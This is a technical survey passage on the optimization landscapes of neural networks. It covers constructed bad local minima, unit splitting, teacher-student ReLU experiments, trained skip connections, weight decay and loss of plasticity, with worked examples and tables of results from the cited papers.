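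Other proofs obtain global convergence by changing the training method. *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* (2025) covers networks with any number of hidden layers, but its method updates one block of variables at a time. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) proves exponential convergence at a fixed, finite width, at a rate that does not depend on the tangent kernel's eigenvalues. It uses a Riemannian gradient flow, which defines steepest descent by a geometry other than ordinary distance between weights. Neither result shows that ordinary gradient descent would reach a global minimum on the same network.

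## Bad local minima built on purpose in deep networks

The convergence proofs for very wide networks cover only the area around a random start. Elsewhere, ReLU networks of any depth and width have bad local minima, which can be constructed by making the biases large enough to turn on every unit for every training example. The network then acts as a linear model on the training data and inherits that model's minima.

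### A network that acts as a straight line

*Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves that bad local minima exist for two-layer ReLU networks with one output, at least two hidden units, trained biases and squared loss. The proof assumes that the inputs are distinct and that no linear function fits the targets exactly.

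Suppose the inputs are 0, 1 and 2 and the targets are 0, 0 and 6. The best straight line is 3x − 1, which predicts −1, 2 and 5, with a loss of 3. The hidden unit max(0, 3x + 1) outputs 1, 4 and 7, so it is active on all three examples. With a head weight of 1 and an output bias of −2, the network reproduces the line. A second hidden unit with input weight 0 and bias 2 is also always active, but it adds nothing to the output because its head weight is 0.

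A small enough change to the weights leaves both units on for every example. The three outputs still lie on a straight line, and no line has a loss below 3, so this point is a local minimum. It is a bad one because 6·max(0, x − 1) fits all three examples exactly. Rescaling the first unit gives infinitely many more bad local minima.

The general proof builds the minimum in the same way from the least-squares solution. Showing that a better point always exists is harder. The theorem covers even almost linear activations, with slope 1 on one side of zero and slightly more on the other. Extra width does not remove the bad minima, because at any width the region where every unit is on has positive volume, and every local minimum inside it is bad.

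The minimum in the example does not lie in a bad valley. Lowering the first unit's bias from 1 to 0 while raising the output bias from −2 to −1 leaves the outputs unchanged. Continuing until the biases reach −1 and 0 turns the unit off for input 0 and reduces the loss to 2.5. Gradually changing the unit to max(0, 6x − 6) then brings the loss to zero. Gradient descent started at the minimum does not follow this path, because the gradient there is zero.

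### The deep version and its test on CIFAR-10

Goldblum and colleagues extend the recipe to any depth, any number of outputs and any continuous loss. The first layer computes part of the linear model and adds a large constant c to keep every unit on. The middle layers pass these values on unchanged, and the last layer completes the linear model and subtracts the contribution of c. Each local minimum of the linear model then gives the network a local minimum with the same outputs. This holds only for linear models whose rank is at most the width of the narrowest layer.

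In deep networks without ReLUs, every local minimum is global if no layer is too narrow. Adding ReLUs usually turns these linear solutions into bad local minima, because the network can then fit the data better than any linear model.

For a test on CIFAR-10, Goldblum and colleagues trained a linear classifier to a loss of 1.57 and a test accuracy of 40.53 percent. They copied it into a multilayer network and trained that network as usual. For comparison, they also trained networks from an ordinary random start and from starts with unusual biases:

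| Start | Loss before training | Loss after training | Gradient length after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.60 | 0.0061 | 0.0074 |
| Linear solution | 1.5702 | 1.5699 | 0.0414 |
| Biases raised by 20 | 31.2 | 2.33 | 0.0090 |
| Biases drawn from −50 to 50 | 51.4 | 2.32 | 0.0048 |
| Biases drawn from −10 to 10, no momentum | 12.2 | 0.22 | 0.0564 |

The network that started at the linear solution stayed there, and all its units were still active on every training example. The theorem explains this run, but not the runs with large biases, which ended at a higher loss than the linear classifier.

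Those runs probably stalled on a nearly flat part of the landscape without reaching a local minimum. The cross-entropy loss is convex in the output head, so wherever the gradient is zero, the head is optimal for the current features. A head of zeros gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth, for a loss of ln 10, or about 2.303, so the loss at a local minimum cannot exceed that value. The runs that ended at 2.33 and 2.32 were above it.

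Momentum, which carries part of the previous steps into each new one, helped training avoid poor results. Without it, biases between −10 and 10 were enough to leave the loss at 0.22, though this is still far below the linear classifier's loss. Runs with momentum failed only with larger biases.

Goldblum and colleagues also estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This eigenvalue, which measures the sharpest curvature, was about 113,599 after training from the linear solution and 24 after training from the default start. They suggest that sharp minima are rare in normal training because they occupy little volume. However, the construction also contributes to the sharpness, because its large biases produce large hidden outputs, and the curvature along a head weight grows with the square of the hidden output it multiplies. Rescaling a unit also changes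 the eigenvalue without changing the function.

ResNet-18, trained with plain gradient descent, reached a loss of 0.00014 from the default initialization. With unusual biases it ended at about 2.30, as it did when all the weights started at zero. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it ended at 4.605, or ln 100. A network that gives every class the same probability has these same losses. The runs show that bad starting weights can make training fail in a modern network, but not that the network ended at a minimum inherited from a good linear classifier.

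### Smooth activations

The recipe uses the straight pieces of the ReLU, but bad local minima can also exist in networks with smooth activations. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, initially conjectured that sufficiently wide networks with suitable activations have no bad local minima. They proved this for one and two training examples, but their proof failed for three, which led them to a counterexample.

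Their main theorem requires only that the activation has a nonzero value, slope and curvature at some point, as sigmoid and many other smooth activations do. For almost all inputs, there are targets that give the network a bad local minimum. This holds at any depth and width, provided the last hidden layer has at least two units. The theorem disproves the 1995 theorem on wide sigmoid networks.

The proof uses weights for which small changes can move the outputs only in a limited set of directions. To first order, the outputs change by a constant plus a linear function of the inputs. To second order, the change also includes products of two input coordinates, some with coefficients that can have only one sign. The proof uses targets for which none of these changes reduces the loss.

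The theorem requires targets that match the inputs so precisely that randomly chosen targets would almost never work. It also requires more than d²/2 + 3d/2 examples, where d is the input dimension. For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, that is 308,504 examples, about five times the size of the training set.

A second theorem, for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and one-dimensional inputs, does not rely on such special targets. It shows that bad minima exist for a set of targets with positive volume, even when the width is at least the number of examples. A third theorem covers activations that are linear on some interval, including ReLU, when every hidden layer is wider than the input dimension d. For almost all data with more than d + 1 examples, it guarantees a local minimum with nonzero loss, which is bad whenever the network can fit the data exactly.

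Ding and colleagues (2019) conclude that the absence of bad local minima may not be the reason wide networks are easier to train.

### Minima inherited from narrower networks

Critical points of a narrow network also give critical points of a wider one. Replacing a hidden unit with two copies that have the same hidden weights w, and splitting its head weight v into λv and (1 − λ)v, leaves the function unchanged for every λ. If the gradient was zero before the split, it is still zero afterwards, so one critical point becomes a line of critical points with the same loss. Splitting the unit into more copies gives a plateau of higher dimension.

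Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, determine which of these points are minima when the activation is smooth. For two copies, the main idea fits in one formula. Move the first copy's hidden weights by (1 − λ)u and the second copy's by −λu, where u is a small vector. The first-order effects cancel, and the loss changes by approximately

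½ λ(1 − λ) uᵀHu.

Here H is the part of the original unit's Hessian that comes from the curvature of the activation, weighted by the errors. If the narrow network was at a local minimum with nonzero loss, there are three main cases:

| uᵀHu for nonzero u | Points that are local minima | Points that are saddles |
|---|---|---|
| Always positive | λ between 0 and 1 | All others |
| Always negative | λ below 0 or above 1 | All others |
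| Positive for some u, negative for others | None | All |

Splitting a unit at a saddle point produces only saddle points. Widening the network therefore tends to create ways out of a bad minimum, but does not always remove it.

In ReLU networks, by contrast, every point on the line is still a local minimum if no training example lies exactly on the unit's threshold and v is not zero. Small changes then leave both copies active on the same examples, so together they can do only what the original unit could do.

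Other ways of adding units usually do not produce critical points. *Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting* (Zhang, Zhang and Luo, 2025) studies which critical points of a wider network represent the same function as a critical point of a narrower network and remain critical for every dataset on which the narrower network's point is critical. Splitting produces such points, but the paper shows that known constructions miss some of them in networks with three hidden layers.

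They also consider new units with arbitrary hidden weights and a head weight of zero. If the narrow network's loss is not zero, then in a two-layer network with a smooth activation and one output, almost every choice of hidden weights gives the new head weight a nonzero gradient, so gradient descent starts using the new unit immediately. In the remaining cases, the gradient is zero and the point is a saddle.

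*Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2018) uses splitting to construct bad local minima in deep sigmoid networks, even when one layer has at least as many units as there are examples. This disproves Nguyen and Hein's conjecture that all local minima of such networks are global. The minima form flat regions, and from some points arbitrarily close to each region, a path leads to lower loss without the loss ever rising. The formula for two copies shows how such a path can arise. If H is positive, λ can move from between 0 and 1 to above 1 at constant loss, and moving the copies apart then lowers the loss.

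Petzka and Sminchisescu prove that every bad minimum belongs to a region of this kind if layer widths never increase after the wide layer. They find that splitting units in deeper layers seems to produce minima only rarely, and more often produces saddles. Steepest descent can still end in one of the flat regions, but they expect the noise in SGD to move the weights out eventually.

### Why a standard start avoids these minima

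These constructions are consistent with the region counts, which allow a small share of exceptions. For instance, in a single-output network with biases and more than d + 1 examples, the region where every unit is on fails the rank test, but it is one of a very large number of regions.

Random weights are also very unlikely to fall into this region. If n inputs are drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, a first-layer unit without a bias is on for all of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For 100 examples, that is less than one in 10³⁰. The recipe keeps the units on by making each bias larger than any value the weights produce on the data.

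This calculation covers only the all-on region at the start of training. Training could reach other bad minima later, so the rarity of this region does not prove that gradient descent succeeds. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the success of normal training partly to starting weights and optimizers that people have refined over many years.

### Whether earlier training can create a bad start

A network trained on a sequence of tasks starts from standard initial weights only on the first task. It starts each later task from the weights that the previous one produced. After many tasks, networks often learn new ones worse than a freshly initialized network would, an effect known as loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, which concerns performance on old tasks. No experiment so far shows that bad local minima cause loss of plasticity. The evidence is stronger for inactive units and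 poor conditioning as causes, but neither explains all the results.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a convolutional network on a sequence of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two ImageNet classes. The network made 250 passes over 1,200 training images per task. Its accuracy on new images reached up to 88 percent in early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it had fallen to about the level of a linear network or below, at every step size they show. An 18-layer residual network that received the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time ended 5 percent less accurate than a network retrained from scratch.

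The fall to linear performance resembles performance at the minima that networks inherit from linear models, but the networks differed internally. In a sequence of MNIST tasks with differently shuffled pixels, up to 25 percent of the units became inactive on all sampled images, the average size of the weights grew, and the hidden features became more redundant. An inactive first-layer unit could never recover in this experiment because no pixel value was negative.

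Randomly reinitializing a tiny fraction of the least-used units during training prevented the loss of plasticity. This supports the view that inactive units contribute to the loss, but reinitializing them also changes the size and diversity of the weights. Dropout made the loss worse even though the share of inactive units, the weight size and the redundancy were similar to those under ordinary training, so its effect is harder to explain.

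*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) connects the effect to unit splitting. If two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients on every batch, so SGD and Adam keep them identical. The network can then compute only what a narrower network could. This confines training to a subspace, but the loss can still fall there, so the network need not be at a local minimum.

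Trained networks were enlarged by duplicating units, then trained further. Under ordinary SGD, the enlarged fully connected network learned only functions that the smaller one could represent. Adding random noise 1 percent as long as the gradient to a single step was enough to start an escape, which suggests that the trap resembles a saddle point. Vision transformers also escaped after a small disturbance but did not move far. In a separate experiment with 40 successive image tasks, the share of inactive or duplicate units rose as training accuracy fell.

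*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that loss of plasticity comes from poor conditioning, meaning that the loss curves far less in some directions than in others. In training on successive ImageNet tasks, the Hessian still had many clearly positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50, but by task 300 only a few stood out from zero.

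Their analysis uses a two-layer ReLU network with a frozen head and a fixed activation pattern. Under gradient descent with step size η, the part of the error along an eigenvector of the tangent kernel matrix is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is now the eigenvalue. After 1,000 steps, almost none of that part remains if ηλ is 0.01, but 99 percent remains if ηλ is 0.00001. Training can therefore leave a large error after a realistic number of steps even when the Jacobian has full rank and no bad minimum is nearby.

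Several existing remedies for plasticity loss also prevented the eigenvalues from collapsing, as did a new method that penalizes large weights and redundant features. Conditioning is therefore a plausible common factor, but it may not be the cause, because the remedies also change other properties of the network.

High rank alone does not guarantee that a network can learn a new task. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) constructs a two-layer ReLU network whose hidden features have rank n − 2 on n examples. The new task has nonzero targets only on the two examples for which every hidden unit is off. The head weights are also zero, so every gradient is zero and training never starts, whereas a sufficiently wide random network removes most of the loss in one step. If the hidden units are strictly below their thresholds on those two examples,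 the point is also a bad local minimum.

Their classification example has rank n − 1, and full-batch gradient descent also gets stuck there. Both examples fall just short of the full rank that would rule out a critical point with nonzero error. The few missing directions are exactly the ones needed to fit the new labels, which no measure computed without the labels can detect.

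## Replacing the finite dataset with unlimited data

The landscape results so far mostly concern the training loss on n examples. The population loss, which is the expected error over all possible inputs, describes training on unlimited data. Most work on it uses a teacher-student setting, in which a student network learns to match the labels from a fixed teacher network. Here both networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, the inputs are independent, normally distributed numbers, and the loss is still squared error.

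This landscape can have bad local minima that trap most training runs, even when the student could copy the teacher exactly. Adding one or two student units helps a great deal if the teacher's units are at right angles to each other. For a different teacher, bad minima exist at every student width.

### What overparameterization means without a dataset

The Jacobian has one row per example, so with unlimited data it has infinitely many rows. No finite network can have more weights than examples, so the full-rank lemma never applies. A zero gradient gives only one equation per weight, which is too few to force the error to zero on every input.

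The useful comparison is now between the student's width K and the teacher's width M. If K is at least M, the student can copy the teacher's units and set any spare ones to zero, so the lowest possible loss is zero. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) calls a student overparameterized if K is greater than M, and notes that practitioners usually use the word differently.

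Averaging over all inputs also smooths the landscape. If two hidden units have weight vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the average product of their outputs is

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π.

When the head is frozen at 1, the loss therefore depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. The loss no longer has activation regions with kinks at their boundaries. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) show in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* that it is twice differentiable wherever every unit has at least one nonzero weight.

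The bad minima built from units that are always on or always off disappear too. A unit without a bias is on for exactly half of all normally distributed inputs, whatever its weights, so bad minima in this setting must have a different cause.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, study a student and a teacher with two units each, where the teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are at most 90 degrees apart. They prove that if neither student unit is zero, every critical point is either a global minimum or a saddle with a direction of downward curvature. When the student's weights start small, both of its units first turn towards the direction halfway between the teacher's units and approach a saddle there. The units then separate, and from typical starting points each ends up matching one teacher unit.

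### Proving that a bad minimum exists

The results are different for larger networks. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied teachers whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Nobody has a formula for all the critical points, so they ran gradient descent to search for bad minima, then proved that a bad minimum lies close to where it stopped.

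Suppose gradient descent stops at a point where the gradient has length at most ε, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is λ > 0, and a constant B bounds the third derivatives nearby. Moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is tiny, this is positive for some small t. The loss is then higher everywhere on a sphere of radius t than at its centre, so the sphere must contain a local minimum. In the experiments this minimum was always less than 0.000002 from the stopping point. The loss cannot fall to zero over such a short distance, so the minimum is bad. Safran and Shamir checked the inequalities with arithmetic of guaranteed precision to rule out rounding errors.

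The theorem covers students and teachers of equal width from 6 to 20 units. It also covers students with one more unit than the teacher, when the teacher has 8 or 10 to 19 units. The minima still exist if the inputs have more dimensions. In high dimensions, randomly chosen teacher vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the loss has bad minima for nearly all teachers of these widths. With fewer than six units, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum.

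To see how often training fails, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of widths up to 20. With two or more extra units, they never encountered a bad minimum. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment for students with no extra units and with one, using 10,000 random starts per combination, and found closely matching failure rates:

| Teacher units | Runs ending in a bad minimum, equal width | Runs ending in a bad minimum, one extra unit |
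|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.2% | 0.07% |
| 11 | 43.7% | 3.8% |
| 14 | 71.7% | 13.5% |
| 17 | 86.8% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 92.5% | 51.5% |

These runs start from ordinary random initializations, unlike the image classifiers, which failed because of extreme initial biases. With one extra unit, failures become common only with larger teachers, but more than half the runs still fail when the teacher has 19 units.

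### Why one extra unit helps

Safran and colleagues use unit splitting to explain part of the improvement. Splitting a ReLU unit usually preserves a bad minimum on a finite dataset. But with normally distributed inputs, some inputs always lie close to the unit's threshold, so the rule for smooth activations applies, and the split point is a saddle if uᵀHu is negative for some direction u that moves the two copies apart.

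They prove that every bad minimum of a student no wider than the teacher has such a unit if the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most M. They could not prove that this condition holds for all minima, but it held for every minimum they found with 6 to 100 units. Splitting any unit at those minima produced a saddle.

Extra width, by contrast, makes the landscape less convenient around the global minima. At equal width, the global minima are isolated points, and the loss is bowl-shaped around each of them. With spare units, they form continuous sets, because several student units can together reproduce one teacher unit. Arbitrarily close to almost any of these minima, the loss curves downwards in some direction. Similarly, the function x²y² reaches its minimum of zero along both axes, but curves downwards in some direction at every point off the axes.

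Safran and colleagues also prove that the ratio of the squared gradient to the loss can be arbitrarily small near these minima. The convergence proofs for very wide networks need a lower bound on this ratio, so they cannot explain why one or two extra units help so much.

The splitting theorem applies only to minima inherited from a narrower student. A wider student could also have new minima, which Safran and colleagues expected to be less common.

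### Units that point the wrong way

Such new minima seem to exist. Huang and colleagues use a head frozen at 1 and teacher units at right angles. They describe the student by its summary statistics, which are the dot products of its weight vectors with each other and with the teacher's. When both networks have 17 units, there are 442 of these numbers, whatever the input dimension. They determine both the loss and their own rate of change under gradient flow, so training can be simulated without the full weight vectors.

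When the student and teacher networks have equal width, the final losses cluster at a few distinct levels. Each level corresponds to a number k₁ of student units that point away from the teacher unit they should match. To calculate the levels, Huang and colleagues divide the student units into these k₁ units and the rest, and assume that units within each group are interchangeable. This reduces the conditions for a critical point to 11 equations, and the losses calculated from their solutions closely match those from the runs.

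A wrong-way unit can remain stuck because the other units adjust to cancel its error. The identity

max(0, z) = ½|z| + ½z

suggests why ReLUs allow this. Reversing a unit's weights turns z into −z, which leaves the first term unchanged. The unit's output is then wrong only by the linear function z, and the other units can supply much of that between them. The erf function, an S-shaped activation, has no such even part, since reversing a unit flips the sign of its whole output. In a few trial runs with 12 units, Huang and colleagues found wrong-way units with leaky ReLUs but none with erf.

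For a teacher with 17 units, they counted how many of 10,000 runs ended in each family:

| Wrong-way units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The remaining runs, almost a fifth of those with 18 units, presumably had more wrong-way units or had not settled. Other counts in the paper give different success rates, either 57.5 or 64.2 percent for 18 units and 77.5 percent for 19. Extra units clearly help, but how much is uncertain.

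One extra unit in the student eliminates the family of minima with a single wrong-way unit. Families with two or more wrong-way units remain, and in them the extra unit has nonzero weights and helps keep the other units in place. Splitting a unit of a narrower student cannot produce these minima, so the splitting theorem does not cover them. The evidence that they are stable is numerical. A solver found them, and training runs ended at them.

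Three further checks suggest that the families are not an artifact of the simplified setting:

- Training the head as well left the success rate at equal width unchanged, at 13.2 percent. With one extra unit it was 67.9 percent, and with two it was 99.5 percent.
- With random teacher weights and 196 to 784 inputs, the loss levels were blurred but the same families appeared.
- With small steps and high-dimensional inputs, SGD that uses new examples at every step follows the same path as gradient flow. One-pass training therefore does not avoid these minima.

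### A teacher with bad minima at every student width

In these experiments, two extra student units were nearly always enough when the teacher units were at right angles. *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo et al., 2026) proves that, for a different teacher, some bad minima remain however many extra units the student has. That teacher has two inputs and three hidden units, with weight vectors of length 1 at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees and head weights of 1. Both student layers are trainable.

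A student with three units has a bad local minimum close to these values, where a unit's size is its head weight times the length of its weight vector:

| Student unit | Angle | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320° | 1.00 |
| 2 | 190° | 1.39 |
| 3 | 65° | 0.60 |

The third unit points almost exactly opposite to the teacher unit at 240 degrees, much like the wrong-way units in the larger networks. The minimum is bad only in the sense that it isn't global. Its loss is about 0.004, compared with 0.97 for a network that always outputs zero.

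Zimmermann and colleagues obtain a bad minimum at any greater width by splitting the third unit into copies that point in the same direction and share its size. Splitting this unit does not create a path to lower loss, because uᵀHu is positive for the direction u that turns it. To prove this, they take any student close to the split one and merge the copies into one unit at their average angle. The merged student is close to the original minimum, so its loss is at least as high as the loss there. Merging never raises the loss, so the student before merging cannot have a lower loss than the minimum either.

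This is compatible with the splitting theorem of Safran and colleagues. Their theorem assumes that the teacher's units are all at right angles to each other, which is impossible for three units in a plane, and it guarantees a saddle for at least one choice of unit, not necessarily every choice.

Zimmermann and colleagues also show that, with two inputs and positive head weights, the student's units at a critical point lie in at most twice as many directions as the teacher has units. A student with 1,000 units trained on the three-unit teacher would have at most six distinct directions at any critical point, so a wide student may use little of its capacity there. The theorem does not show how often gradient descent ends at a bad critical point.

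### How a trained linear skip removes bad minima

A linear skip connection adds a term b·x to the output, where x is the input and b is a vector of trained weights. With this term, a unit that points in exactly the wrong direction can still be part of a perfect fit, because max(0, −z) + z equals max(0, z).

The identity for the ReLU also splits the loss into two parts. Let S be the sum of the student's hidden weight vectors, each multiplied by its head weight, and T the same sum for the teacher. Without a skip,

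loss = (loss with every max(0, z) replaced by ½|z|) + ⅛|S − T|².

With a skip, the second term becomes ½|b − b*|², where b* is the best skip for the current hidden units. Training can reduce this term to zero by changing b alone. The hidden units then only have to fit the absolute-value part of the teacher's function.

Zimmermann and colleagues prove that every local minimum with a trained skip has zero loss under these conditions:

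- The teacher's head weights are positive.
- The teacher's hidden weight vectors lie in one plane, although the inputs can have any dimension.
- The student is at least as wide as the teacher.
- The student's head weights are zero or positive at the minimum.

The proof assumes a bad minimum exists and derives a contradiction. A unit with zero head weight would provide a way to lower the loss, so every student unit must be active. All of them must also lie in the teacher's plane. Since |z| is the same for z and −z, only the line through each weight vector matters, not which way it points. The student's lines must then alternate with the teacher's around the circle, which is impossible if the student has more units than the teacher. If the widths are equal, the loss curves downward along an explicit change to the student's weights, so the point is not a minimum.

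AI did a substantial part of the mathematical discovery and proof search. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, verified the results, including a trigonometric inequality for the equal-width case for which the researchers could not produce a readable proof.

The conditions exclude most normally trained students, because standard random initialization makes about half the head weights negative. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the theorem also holds for teachers whose weight vectors do not lie in a plane, but their proof relies on the order of lines around a circle, which has no obvious counterpart in higher dimensions. The theorem also does not describe where gradient descent goes.

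### Returning to large finite datasets

The bad minima that Safran and Shamir found also appear on large datasets. As the number of examples grows, the training loss approaches the population loss everywhere in a bounded set of weights. Each of these minima is the centre of a small sphere on which the population loss is higher than at the centre by a fixed margin. On a large enough dataset, the training loss is also higher on the sphere than at the centre, so a local minimum lies inside it. This is consistent with the region counts for finite data, because those apply only when there are at least as many weights as examples.

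The guarantee for skip connections only partly carries over. Zimmermann and colleagues call a local minimum r-stable if no point within distance r has a lower training loss. They prove that, for every r, if the inputs resemble a normal distribution closely enough, every r-stable minimum that meets the other conditions has zero training loss. A large random sample of normally distributed inputs is close enough with high probability. But the proof does not give the number of examples required, and no one has ruled out bad minima with a smaller radius.

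### What this means for skip connections in deep networks

The skip theorem shows that changing the architecture can remove bad minima that extra width cannot, but it does not explain why deep residual networks train well. Their skip connections usually pass values unchanged to later layers, whereas the skip in the theorem is a trained linear map directly from the input to the output. The proof also depends on the formula for the average product of two hidden units, which has no counterpart in deeper networks. Zimmermann and colleagues leave open how a skip affects the loss landscapes of deep networks.

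The convergence proofs for very wide residual networks show a different benefit: small deviations grow more slowly with depth. However, these proofs apply only near a random initialization. Goldblum and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 still failed to train when its biases were initialized to unusual values.

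## Adding weight decay and changing the size of the initial weights

A trained skip connection removes bad minima by changing the network, whereas weight decay changes the loss. For plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to adding λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, study this penalty in two-layer ReLU networks with both layers trained. Their loss is

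(1/n) Σ (F(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ × (sum of all squared weights).

They prove that most activation regions contain a global minimum of this penalized loss and no bad local minimum, but their result requires a width that grows roughly as the smaller of nᵈ and 2ⁿ. The corresponding result without weight decay requires only about n/d units. They also prove that gradient flow from small starting weights can fail to reach the global minimum at any width.

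### Why the penalty leaves fewer best solutions

Many choices of a unit's head weight v and hidden weights w give the same output. Among these, the penalty v² + |w|² is smallest when |v| = |w|, where it equals 2|v||w|. At a minimum of the penalized loss, each unit therefore adds 2λ times the length of its product vector vw to the loss.

In the two-unit network with inputs 1 and −1 and targets 1 and 2, the exact fits form a two-dimensional set when both layers are trained, because each unit's output stays the same if its head weight is multiplied by a positive factor and its hidden weight is divided by it. With weight decay of λ = 0.05, the outputs that minimize the regularized loss are 0.9 and 1.9. If the head weights are positive, only two settings of the weights reach this minimum, and they differ only in which unit fits which example.

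Weight decay also shrinks the set of global minima in wider networks. In *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, Eshima and Yamada (2026) show that for networks with one-dimensional inputs and no biases, it reduces the dimension of this set from 2m − 2 to m − 2, where m is the number of hidden units. With 100 units, the dimension falls from 198 to 98 in a 200-dimensional parameter space. Boursier and colleagues use this reduction to explain why weight decay can make the global minimum harder to find, even though it seems to make the loss more convex.

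### Collecting the right hidden units

Because the full-rank lemma does not hold with weight decay, Boursier and colleagues instead count the regions that contain a best solution. Each region also fixes the sign of each head weight, so a unit's type consists of its on/off pattern and its head sign. They count only regions that some weights can produce, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier two-layer count.

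Merging two units of the same type by adding their product vectors leaves the outputs on the training data unchanged and does not raise the penalty, since the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. By an earlier theorem, some global minimum has at most n + 1 nonzero units, all of different types. Any region with at least one unit of each of these types contains this minimum, because the remaining units can be set to zero, and zero lies on the boundary of every region.

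Such a region also has no bad local minimum. Within it, the outputs are linear in the product vectors and the penalty is a sum of their lengths, so the loss is convex in these vectors. Moving straight towards the global minimum therefore lowers the loss from any point where the loss is higher than at that minimum.

The rest is a coupon collector's problem, as in the one-dimensional count without weight decay. The number of types, q, is twice the number of on/off patterns a single unit can produce, because each pattern can come with either head sign. A random region assigns each unit a random type, and the units must include n + 1 particular types. A width of q ln((n + 1)/ε) is enough for this to happen in all but a fraction ε of the regions. For ten examples in two dimensions and ε = 0.01, there are 40 types and the width is about 280. In ten dimensions, there are 2,048 types and the width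 is about 14,300. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, q has about 5,000 digits.

### A lower bound for orthogonal inputs

An exponential width can be necessary when the inputs are orthogonal. Suppose there are 20 such inputs, each with length 1 and target 1. If 20 units each fit one example, their product vectors have lengths that add up to 20. A single unit that is on for all 20 examples needs a product vector of length only √20, or about 4.5.

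The best solution therefore includes a unit that is on for every example with a positive target and another that is on for every example with a negative target. Let n* be the number of examples in the larger of these two groups. A random unit is on for every example in that group with probability 2^(−n*), so at most a fraction m·2^(−n*) of the regions contains a global minimum. This holds for any λ below a threshold that depends on the data.

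For 1,000 units and n* = 20, the fraction is at most 1,000/1,048,576, or about 0.1 percent. If there are 20 positive and 20 negative targets, and half the head weights are positive and half negative, nearly every region contains an exact fit, but at most one in a thousand contains the best penalized solution.

When a unit is off for example k, only weight decay changes w·xₖ, because the examples are orthogonal. Weight decay shrinks this value towards zero but never makes it positive. Boursier and colleagues show that the units' on/off patterns stay fixed throughout training. If the starting hidden weights are equally likely to point in any direction, gradient flow therefore misses the global minimum with probability at least 1 − m·2^(−n*), whatever the size of those weights.

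With equally many positive and negative targets, the lower bound on the width is about 2^(n/2), which is less than the sufficient width of 2ⁿ. The bound also uses orthogonal inputs, which need at least n dimensions, so it does not show that low-dimensional data require nᵈ units. Missing the global minimum may not matter much in practice, since the network can still fit the data with a norm only slightly above the smallest possible. Boursier and colleagues suspect that this is often the case but leave the question open.

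### What random regions contain

The evidence for low-dimensional data comes from experiments. Boursier and colleagues drew normally distributed inputs, generated the targets with a ten-unit teacher and set λ to 0.01. For each setting, they sampled 100 possible regions on each of five datasets and solved the convex problem inside each region.

The fraction of regions with a global minimum approached 1 once the width exceeded q. At smaller widths, few regions contained one, and the fraction with a bad minimum reached about 0.1. Many regions therefore contained neither, so training would leave them for a neighbouring region. The test for bad minima checked only whether the gradient was close to zero, so some of the minima it counted may be saddle points.

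Choosing the regions by drawing weights from a normal distribution gave similar results. With orthogonal inputs, almost every region without a global minimum contained a bad minimum. But for much larger datasets labelled by the ten-unit teacher, bad minima almost disappeared, even at widths well below the threshold. Boursier and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the targets, which suggests that q can greatly overstate the width needed for structured data.

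### How small starting weights can prevent an exact fit

The outcome of training depends on the initial weights, even though the region count does not. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves that without weight decay, a network with small initial weights can fail to fit three examples, no matter how many units it has.

The three training examples have inputs near −1, 0 and 1 and targets near 1, 0 and 1. The hidden units have biases, and two units are enough to fit the examples exactly. When all the weights are tiny, the network's output is almost zero, so each example affects the units' updates in proportion to its target. The units' weight vectors change direction much faster than they grow. Every unit with a positive output weight either ends up outputting zero on all three examples and stops changing, or turns towards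 the same direction, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by their targets.

Here that direction has almost no slope and a positive bias, so the aligned units are on for all three examples. They then grow together and act as a single linear function. Training converges to the least-squares line, which is close to 2/3 everywhere. The output is about 1/3 too low at the two ends and 2/3 too high in the middle.

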